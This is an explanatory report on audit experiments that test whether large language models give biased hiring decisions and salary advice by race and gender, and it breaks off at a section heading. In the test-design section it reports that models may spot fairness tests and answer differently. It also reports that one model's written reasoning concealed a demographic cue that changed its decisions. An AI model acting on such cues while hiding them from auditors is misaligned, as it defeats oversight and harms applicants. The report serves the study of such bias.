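# Does bias in AI advice change who is hired and what they are paid? How the question is studied and what the evidence shows

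## How an AI system's answer can reach a job offer or a salary

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft job adverts, sort applications, score tests and interviews, and work out what pay to offer. Job seekers also use it to write their applications and find out what a job should pay. Much of this now runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer written requests, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some hiring software is older and narrower, such as programs that compare an applicant's test results with those of a company's current staff.

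Researchers have often found that an LLM's answer can change when they change only the name or gender in an application. This alone doesn't establish that anyone is denied a job or paid less, because several steps, and usually several people, come between a model's output and a signed contract.

### One vacancy, step by step

Suppose a logistics company needs a payroll manager. Someone at the company writes an advert, perhaps with an LLM, and a job site's software selects which users will see it. The advert might not state the salary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed showing that 57.8% of US postings included employer-provided pay information in September 2024, up from 18.4% in February 2020. When the salary is missing, applicants have to guess it, and they can easily ask a chatbot.

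People then apply, many with an LLM's help, and the company screens their applications. Automation matters most at this stage because there are so many applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor whose clients received 2,404 applications per position on average. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, and a model scored each applicant's play between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position, and employers typically rejected the rest.

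Those who pass go on to an interview, with a person or with software that records and scores the answers. The company then picks someone and makes an offer. Even without AI, first offers differ between men and women. *Harvard Business Review*'s *Pay Inequality Starts at the Initial Offer* (2026) describes a study of 738,000 US offers from 2017 to 2020, in which women's first offers averaged 5.5% less than men's after controls for the job and the applicant's qualifications. The candidate may then negotiate, though only about one job-seeker in three does, according to research that OpenAI cites. Later raises often start from the first salary, so a low first salary can reduce pay for years. An LLM can advise the employer or the candidate at any of these steps.

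An AI system's answer can therefore affect the outcome by six pathways, which differ mainly in who still has a decision to make:

- A model rejects or ranks applicants itself, and no person looks at those near the bottom.
- A model advises a recruiter, who can overrule it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this arrangement on 528 people.
- A model writes the application, and an employer (or the employer's own model) judges the text.
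- A model tells a worker what salary to ask for.
- A model tells an employer what to pay. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-Nuai (2026), in *What Happens When AI Sets Wages*, had eight LLMs do this for 60,000 freelancers' profiles.
- Many employers reuse one vendor's scores. At pymetrics, 42 models each screened for more than one company, so a rejection by one company entailed a rejection by any other that used the same model.

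### How common this is

Official statistics give only an upper limit on the share of employers that use AI to read CVs. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses. Employers that use software to read CVs should be counted in that 11.8%, although some firms surely buy hiring software without thinking of it as AI.

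Polls by companies that sell CV tools give far higher numbers for the United States. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* puts the share of companies using AI in hiring at 57%, based on an August 2025 poll. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) cites another poll, in which 87% of hiring managers used AI in at least one part of recruitment. The two polls put different questions to different groups, and neither is a sound basis for a precise rate. Still, AI use is widespread among US employers, and screening is a leading use.

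How often a person checks a rejection matters more here, and the figures are worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 vendor poll in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In a poll that HR Dive reported, only 26% of companies required human oversight of every rejection. In WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them. These figures conflict less than they seem to, since a company can review most rejections without requiring review of all. But they count companies or managers, so none of them measures the share of applicants whom no person considered.

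The best evidence on this point comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which spoke to more than 30 employers. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), employers tended to automate the early stages. The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates. Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if no human has "meaningful" involvement in it, and a recruiter clicking to confirm a list may not count. Many of the employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to the ICO passage quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The employers were not a random sample, but the regulator looked at what they did as well as how they described it.

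The main source on pay advice is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has an interest in the result. Its researchers counted nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings from US users in January and February 2026. The largest group, 26.3%, asks for arithmetic, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly salary, and 18.4% concern running a business. Questions about what a particular role, a role at a named company, or an occupation pays together make up 40%. Most of the messages do not ask for help in a negotiation, but a biased answer to one of these questions about what a job pays could still lower what someone asks for.

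### The audit experiment

Most of the evidence on bias in these systems comes from audit experiments on paper, a method that social scientists first developed to study human employers. The researcher sends out applications that are the same on average except for a cue to identity, usually a name, and compares the responses. Ordinary statistics cannot settle whether employers discriminate, because two workers who look alike in a survey may look different to an employer who has seen their CVs and met them. Researchers had earlier tried sending matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two people are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. Using paper applications avoids both problems.

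The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), which built on earlier work done mostly in Britain. In 2001 and 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They typically sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. They then waited for calls to the voicemail boxes they had set up.

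Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names received a callback (an invitation to interview) 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names. Having a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names.

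Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a scale large enough to study individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, choosing up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each firm, each in a different county, and aiming for eight applications per vacancy. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between firms, and the most discriminating fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

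In their results, men and women did equally well overall because some firms favoured men, others favoured women, and the two cancelled out. Anyone who tests a model and reports only one average could miss bias in the same way.

An audit of an employer tests the whole hiring procedure, including both software and people. Kline and colleagues checked whether the gaps depended on which outside company ran a firm's hiring website. The gaps varied little between these companies, so screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why firms differed. However, the fieldwork ran from 2019 to 2021, before employers had today's LLMs.

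Both studies measured callbacks, not job offers or pay. Bertrand and Mullainathan expected fewer interviews to mean fewer offers, but wrote that they could not translate their results into gaps in hiring or earnings. Kline and colleagues cite later research in which unequal callbacks predicted hiring decisions, but note that an audit can miss bias that appears only at later stages.

### A gap in the model and a disparity among people

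The same experiment is quick to run on an LLM, which can rate thousands of applications in an afternoon, with no wait for employers to call back. The *model gap* is the difference in the LLM's output that the identity cue alone causes. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in what actually happens to them, whatever the reason. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat the model gap as a measure of the disparity.

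*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, shows how a gap in an AI system's ratings can have almost no effect on who is selected. The researchers took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They had the LLM GPT-3.5 rate the candidates from 1 to 5, and it gave the female and minority versions moderately higher ratings. They also had it rate the unaltered applications. With a pass mark of 3, men and women passed at nearly the same rate, and so did Black, Hispanic and white applicants. Almost everyone cleared that mark, so a slightly higher rating changed little. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants passed more often, the opposite of what the gap in ratings would suggest, though the estimates are imprecise. These selections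 were hypothetical, because the district did not, as far as the researchers knew, use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

The model receives no name or overt sign of race from the pymetrics games, so an auditor who swapped names would find no gap. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found that Black applicants did markedly worse for some positions. Patterns of play can differ between groups for reasons related or unrelated to the job. The researchers did not test whether the games predict good work, so we cannot tell from their data which kind of reason explains the gap.

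US regulators judge whether a disparity is large enough to worry about using the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants pass, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. In this example, the standard test gives a value of about 2.1, just over the usual cut-off of 1.96. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women had passed instead, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the test value would be below 1 and chance could explain the difference.

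The ratio depends heavily on whether applications are pooled or examined job by job. Across all pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which raises no concern under the rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants after a correction for the number of tests.

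A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out discrimination either. The callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment give a ratio of 0.67. Those in the later study give 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though that study assigned names at random and found a gap far too consistent to be due to chance.

### Three links

To establish that biased AI advice changes who gets a job or what the job pays, researchers must show that the model's answer differs because of who the person is or appears to be, that someone or some automated rule acts on the difference, and that the outcome changes as a result. A later section puts this in formal causal terms.

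In the payroll manager example, an LLM might tell a woman to ask for $88,000 when it would have told a man with the same record to ask for $90,000. This difference in advice is the first link, and an audit can detect it in an afternoon. The second link, her following the advice, fails if she instead asks for what a friend in the same job earns. The third, her request affecting the offer, fails if the company pays every new payroll manager $85,000 and does not negotiate. If she asks for less and the company would have paid more, she starts on a lower salary than he would have.

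## Audit experiments on models that screen applicants

Researchers have run many audit experiments on LLMs that screen job applicants, and the results conflict. Some models favour men and others women, and some favour white applicants and others Black applicants. Even audits of the same model have produced opposite results. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers build the tests.

### Building an audit

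Audit experiments start with a set of job applications. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,007 entry-level US job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, following the method Kline and colleagues had used to study human employers. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender. Gaebler and colleagues instead altered real applications, which keeps the messy detail of real CVs.

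The researcher then needs names that each signal one race and one gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) combines common surnames from the census with a list of 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups, which earlier researchers compiled from US voter and mortgage records. To check that their models picked up the cue, Gaebler and colleagues asked them to state each invented applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. Some audits add subtler cues. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), for example, puts an award or a role in a professional organisation at the end of the résumé to hint at the applicant's group.

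Researchers then write a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it one candidate's profile, along with the firm, job title, location and date of the posting. They asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. They set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, to zero. Other researchers ask for a score, a choice between two candidates, or a ranking of several.

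When a model answers yes or no, the model gap is the share of white-named candidates who get a yes minus the share of Black-named candidates who do. Only pairs in which one candidate gets a yes and the other gets a no affect the gap. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired data, gives (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

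When the applications do not come in pairs, researchers use a regression. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing the experience, education, skills and names at random. They had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100 and then fitted an equation of this form:

score = baseline + b₁ × (Black woman) + b₂ × (white woman) + b₃ × (Black man) + controls + error

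Each term in brackets is 1 if the name belongs to that group and 0 if it doesn't, so each b is the average number of points the group gains or loses compared with white men. The controls include length of education, number of past jobs, the position and the state. Because the names are assigned at random, the controls should not change the estimates much.

### Results by model generation

Gao and colleagues audited fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues give a smaller gap, 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, for the large US employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Seven of the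 nine gaps remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models, and the smallest of these seven is 0.61 points.

The results for gender look similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with gender results, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini), and not measurable in 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini).

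Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. They think early models reproduced the bias in their training data, later ones overcorrected, and the newest have begun to move close to neutral. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from before the change. That model was also unusual in approving 91% of candidates. Its two-point gap means it rejected roughly 8% of white-named candidates and 10% of Black-named ones.

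Audits of GPT-3.5 disagree with each other. Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated women and minority applicants higher, while Gao and colleagues found the reverse. An and colleagues found that it scored women higher and Black men lower. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with more than 750,000 prompts, reports a preference for hiring candidates with white women's names. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so these researchers may not all have tested the same version. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two screening audits that used the same version and still disagreed. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

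Gaebler and colleagues, however, tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 from 2023, and found moderately higher ratings for women across the models and generally higher ratings for minority applicants. It is therefore safer to read Gao and colleagues' result as evidence that recent models do not favour white or male names in their set-up. It is much less clear whether older models in general did.

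The starkest result against Black applicants comes from text-embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three of these models. Over about three million comparisons, the models preferred white-associated names in 85% of cases and Black-associated names in 9%, and men's names in 52% and women's in 11% (University of Washington, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names*, 2024). Black men were disadvantaged in up to 100% of cases (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). Embedding models measure similarity rather than answer questions, so these figures are a poor guide to what a chatbot would do with the same CVs. They may still matter for employers whose software finds candidates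 by searching a large database.

### What an average can hide

An and colleagues' results show why race and gender should be studied together. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Averaged over men and women, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because Black women's higher scores largely offset Black men's lower ones.

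GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 means that some applicants scored five points lower. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The results were similar when the researchers added real job adverts to the prompt.

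The journal version of the study covers five models, four of them newer than GPT-3.5. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than white men. An and colleagues estimate that these score differences change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. This seems to conflict with the finding that no model since 2024 favours white names. Both findings could be true, because Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model without splitting it by gender, but their published data are not enough to tell.

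A model with an average gap of zero can still be quite inconsistent in individual cases. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models with no significant race gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 of 24,024 pairs (7.4%), a higher rate than GPT-3.5's. These split decisions were almost evenly divided, with 871 favoring the white-named candidate and 904 the Black-named one. Some of them may be random, because hosted models are not perfectly repeatable even at a temperature of zero. Still, an applicant near the borderline could easily have received the opposite answer under another name.

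The overall callback rate also varied between tests. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test with the same prompt. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is many times larger than any race or gender gap it reports.

### Scoring one CV or choosing between two

Most of the audits so far show the model one application at a time. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two applications. LLMs wrote 10 CVs and 10 job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each model received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and picked the better candidate. It later received the same pair with the names swapped.

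The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 chose women more often than men. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the preference disappeared, so the gender cues must have caused it. But when the same models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference was negligible, and no model showed a significant gap. Forcing a model to choose between two nearly equal candidates seems to reveal a preference that is too weak to change their scores.

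The order of the candidates affected the models' choices more than gender did. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly preferred whoever came first. This doesn't explain the preference for women, because each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so a model that always chose the first candidate would pick the man once and the woman once. If anything, the order effect makes the measured preference for women smaller. A real screening tool that lists candidates in a fixed order doesn't make this swap, so a candidate's position could affect whether they are chosen.

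The effect of order is strongest in *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), which tested six fairly small open models, meaning models that anyone can download, on 332,044 job adverts from an Indian government portal. Each model was given an advert, but no résumés, and recommended either "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" for an interview. The prompt described the two as equally qualified. As a check, the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms.". The last column below is the simple average of the results from the two orders.

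| Model | Chose the woman, original order | Chose the woman, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Three of the six models favoured women in the original order, so these figures don't support the abstract's claim that most models tend to favour men. Ministral, which appeared the most biased against women, was choosing almost entirely by position.

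The study is more convincing on which jobs the models matched to which gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half the adverts, then compared the advertised pay. For Llama-3.1, the jobs that went to women paid about 9% less. Ministral had the largest gap, at more than 50%, while Llama-3 gave women the better-paid jobs. Llama-3.1 also chose women more often for personal care work and men more often for construction. It gave the same answers in either order, but its answers changed with other parts of the prompt. It chose women for 11% of the adverts when told to adopt a disagreeable personality, and for more than 95% when told to adopt a very open one.

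The lean towards women also appears when models are given résumés, as in real screening, and in tests outside the West. This matters because a model given only two candidates' titles may rely on a stereotype, as it has no other information about them. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 real résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them in Japanese. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the gap was significant for four of the five models.

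### A test designed to separate bias from format

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, aimed to measure how much an audit's result depends on the form of the question. They were following up Martin Lukk's work on charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If hiring worked the same way, much of the disagreement between audits would be an artefact of how the question was asked.

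One audit experiment used 12 invented profiles in each of three fields (hiring, lending and emergency medicine). Each profile appeared under 40 different names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. The experiment tested five current models, two of them open (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model rated profiles from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked them in groups of four, with ties allowed. The experiment used 40,726 requests in total.

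Some of the ranking requests tested for bias openly by showing one profile four times under names of four different races. Others disguised the test by mixing four profiles of unequal quality. Across all the disguised requests, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every place in the list, so a preference would show up in the total even though no single request revealed the purpose. In one kind of control request, four profiles differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. In the other, four profiles of unequal quality all carried names of the same race and gender.

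The reversal did not appear. Vohra and Ravikiran had planned 36 comparisons (three fields, four groups and three formats). Testing this many at the 5% level would produce about two false positives by chance, so they corrected for it, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base of 56%.

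The ratings still slightly favored Black names, which scored 0.047 points higher in hiring on the five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) ran from 0.002 to 0.092. Four of the five models rated Black names higher. The researchers accept that someone could read this as a small but consistent advantage.

To check that a null result would be informative, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the emergency-medicine rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, and the disparities in dispute are about this size. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 12,000 more ranked positions for hiring, which let them rule out a penalty for Black names larger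 than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. That limit is below the largest penalty in Lukk's study. They could not rule out such a penalty for lending or medicine. The yes-or-no test in hiring was more sensitive and should have detected an overall gap of about half a percentage point.

Gao and colleagues also audited Qwen3.5 and found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Here it favoured them by 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval that reached zero. The studies used different prompts, profiles and scales, so we can't tell which of these caused the results to differ.

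Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models can tell that someone is testing them. A model might answer more carefully when a request looks like a test, and an audit would then understate its bias in normal use. They showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. Given a list of options, the models labelled all of the obvious rankings as fairness tests, but they also chose that label for 74% of the disguised controls, which contained no racial or gender contrast, so the list evidently led them to that answer. When the question was open-ended, they identified 89% of the obvious rankings as tests of bias, 2% of the disguised ones and none of the single profiles.

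The models tied the candidates in every ranking where the test was obvious. They also tied every group that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The prompt allowed equal ranks, so a tie was the correct answer for otherwise identical CVs. This kind of side-by-side audit therefore can't show whether a model has no preference or recognises the test and suppresses one. Audits that show one CV at a time seem less prone to this problem, at least with models like these.

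List position again affected the rankings. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that position mattered more than race or gender.

In one follow-up test, the researchers reworded the prompt, and Black names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points. But their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared like with like, the difference fell to 0.01. Anyone who reports an audit on a subset of the applications should check for this imbalance.

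The study is limited by its small set of twelve invented profiles and its use of names as the only cue. The prompts were also only a couple of sentences long and named no employer. Four of the five models ran with reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem in text. However, in a small rerun with reasoning on, the lean in the ratings shrank further.

### Adding what a real employer would add

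Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps when they made the prompt longer. They first ran a simple audit like those in earlier studies, and included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias, as in the earlier work.

They then added details an employer might plausibly include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. They kept the instructions against discrimination. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap overall was about 12 points. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

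The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from the Meta careers page text, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding, but it returned when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its written reasoning, so a recruiter who read it would have seen no sign of bias.

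In the open models, the researchers could also find the pattern of internal activity that differs between, for example, Black and white names, and set it to the midpoint for every applicant. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. The result is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race and gender was driving the decisions, rather than an accident of the wording.

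These two studies tested different things, so neither refutes the other. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts on models from 2026, and Karvonen and Marks used long prompts on models that are now more than a year old. Neither study tested whether the newer models stay neutral when the prompt includes a careers page. Karvonen and Marks do show that a model that appears unbiased with a short prompt can show bias with a fuller one. An employer therefore can't rely on a published finding of no bias to conclude that its own system is unbiased.

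The same caution applies to the gaps. Karvonen and Marks chose the companies and the wording themselves, used résumés from information technology, and usually left out a detailed job description, which almost any real screening tool would include. Their 12-point gap is at the high end of what they found across many combinations and should not be taken as the typical bias of a tool in use. Neither study tested a vendor's actual prompt.

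### What the result covers

Hoffstedde and colleagues found that deleting the name from résumés removed nearly all of the advantage for women, while an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Other details can also reveal an applicant's race or gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from teaching applications, LLMs could still infer the applicants' race and gender accurately. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, and several models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. An audit that changes only names would miss this kind of bias.

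Most of the cues are also American. In India, caste may matter more than the categories used in US audits, but there is little evidence from there. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts to suggest a different caste, gender or region had no significant effect.

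A well-run screening audit can therefore show a difference in the model's answer, which is the first step by which biased advice could affect who gets a job, but only for the prompt, model and cue that the researcher tested. A company that switches to a newer model, pastes its careers page into the prompt or starts comparing candidates side by side would have to run the audit again.

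## Audit experiments on salary advice

LLMs that favour women when they screen applicants can still suggest paying them less. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found both patterns across seven older models. They gave the models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked, in separate requests, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet five of the seven suggested lower pay for women on average. A screening audit is therefore a poor guide to a model's pay advice.

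### How a salary audit differs

As in audits of CV screening, the researcher changes one cue to identity and compares the answers. Here the answer is a sum of money, so the gap can be measured in dollars and as a percentage of salary. The user also receives the full gap, whereas a small gap in CV scores matters only near the employer's cut-off. For example, someone given a figure of $88,000 instead of $90,000 has received lower advice, whether or not it affects their pay.

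Salary advice has no correct answer to check it against. It depends partly on how hard the candidate should push, which varies with the employer, the candidate's other options and how much risk the candidate will accept. An auditor can show that a model gives men and women different figures, but not which figure is wrong.

The user may also be either a worker deciding what salary to ask for or an employer deciding what to offer. A model might reasonably give them different figures for the same job, so researchers have to test the two roles separately.

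### Advice to workers

For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024 for an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google as a program manager. They varied the graduate's pronouns (four settings), university (50) and degree subject (19), and wrote each prompt in the voice of either the graduate or the hiring manager. They sent each of the 7,600 resulting prompts to each version 13 times, for a total of 98,800 prompts per version.

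When the graduate asked, all four versions suggested more for "he/him" than for "she/her". The difference averaged about $1,000, or 1% of the salary. When the hiring manager asked, the two newest versions showed no gap between men and women that passed the researchers' strict significance test. GPT-4 Turbo suggested $132 more for men, and GPT-4o suggested $551 more for women.

The model version affected the suggested salary far more than gender did. When the user wrote as the graduate, the average suggestion was higher with the newest version than with the oldest, by $20,197 according to the paper's text and $34,028 according to its table of tests. Even the smaller figure is about twenty times the gender gap. At the time, ChatGPT moved free users to an older model once they reached their limit on the newest one, so the same person could get a much lower suggestion later in the day. The user's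 role also made a large difference. With GPT-4 Turbo, the average suggestion was $22,907 higher for the graduate than for the hiring manager.

Some of the larger pronoun effects came from mentioning pronouns at all. One version of GPT-3.5 suggested salaries $3,936 higher to graduates who gave their pronouns as "they/them" than to graduates who gave none. Comparing "he" with "she" avoids this problem because both prompts state pronouns.

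In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found that the gap persists in newer models and can be much larger. They ran 86,000 queries in two experiments. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests for advice, modelled on what managers had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, who worked as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. Suggestions to men were $2,408 higher on average (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720), and the gap favoured men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

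In the second experiment, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four suggested higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594) and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915), with a pooled average of $5,820.

That average depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received the same number of queries, so without it the average would fall to about $2,450. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap and the results for each model than on the pooled figure. With 20,000 answers per model, even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so the size of a gap is more informative than its statistical significance. The gaps were between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly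 chosen answer to a man would be higher than one to a woman between 54% and 65% of the time. A user who compared one answer with a friend's would be unlikely to notice the smaller gaps.

The models also gave men a wider range to bargain over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested ranges $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. For GPT-5.4-mini, the widths were $57,618 and $55,093. Born and colleagues interpret this as greater flexibility for men. Some of the difference could come from the higher salaries suggested for men, since a range of plus or minus 15% covers more dollars when the target is higher.

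Other developers' models show the gap too, though less consistently. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary to request for a junior or senior "specialist" job in Denver, in one of five fields. The prompt stated the user's sex but no education or experience, and the researchers ran each version 30 times. In their charts, they marked 12 of the 40 comparisons between men and women as statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. Only senior jobs in medicine had a significant gap in all four models. The researchers describe some of the salaries suggested to women as substantially lower, but they show the amounts only in charts, so the percentage gap is hard to determine.

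The paper's overall count, 111 significant differences out of 400, includes comparisons between ethnic groups and between expatriates, migrants and refugees, as well as between men and women. Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the traits with the highest and lowest average salary suggestions into a deliberately extreme pair, a "male Asian expatriate" and a "female Hispanic refugee". The man received significantly higher suggestions in 35 of 40 cases, though a model might also treat refugee status as a hint about someone's work history. The researchers worry that a chatbot with a memory could combine such details from earlier conversations, even if the user didn't mention them when asking about pay, but they did not test this.

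### The $280,000 and $400,000 example

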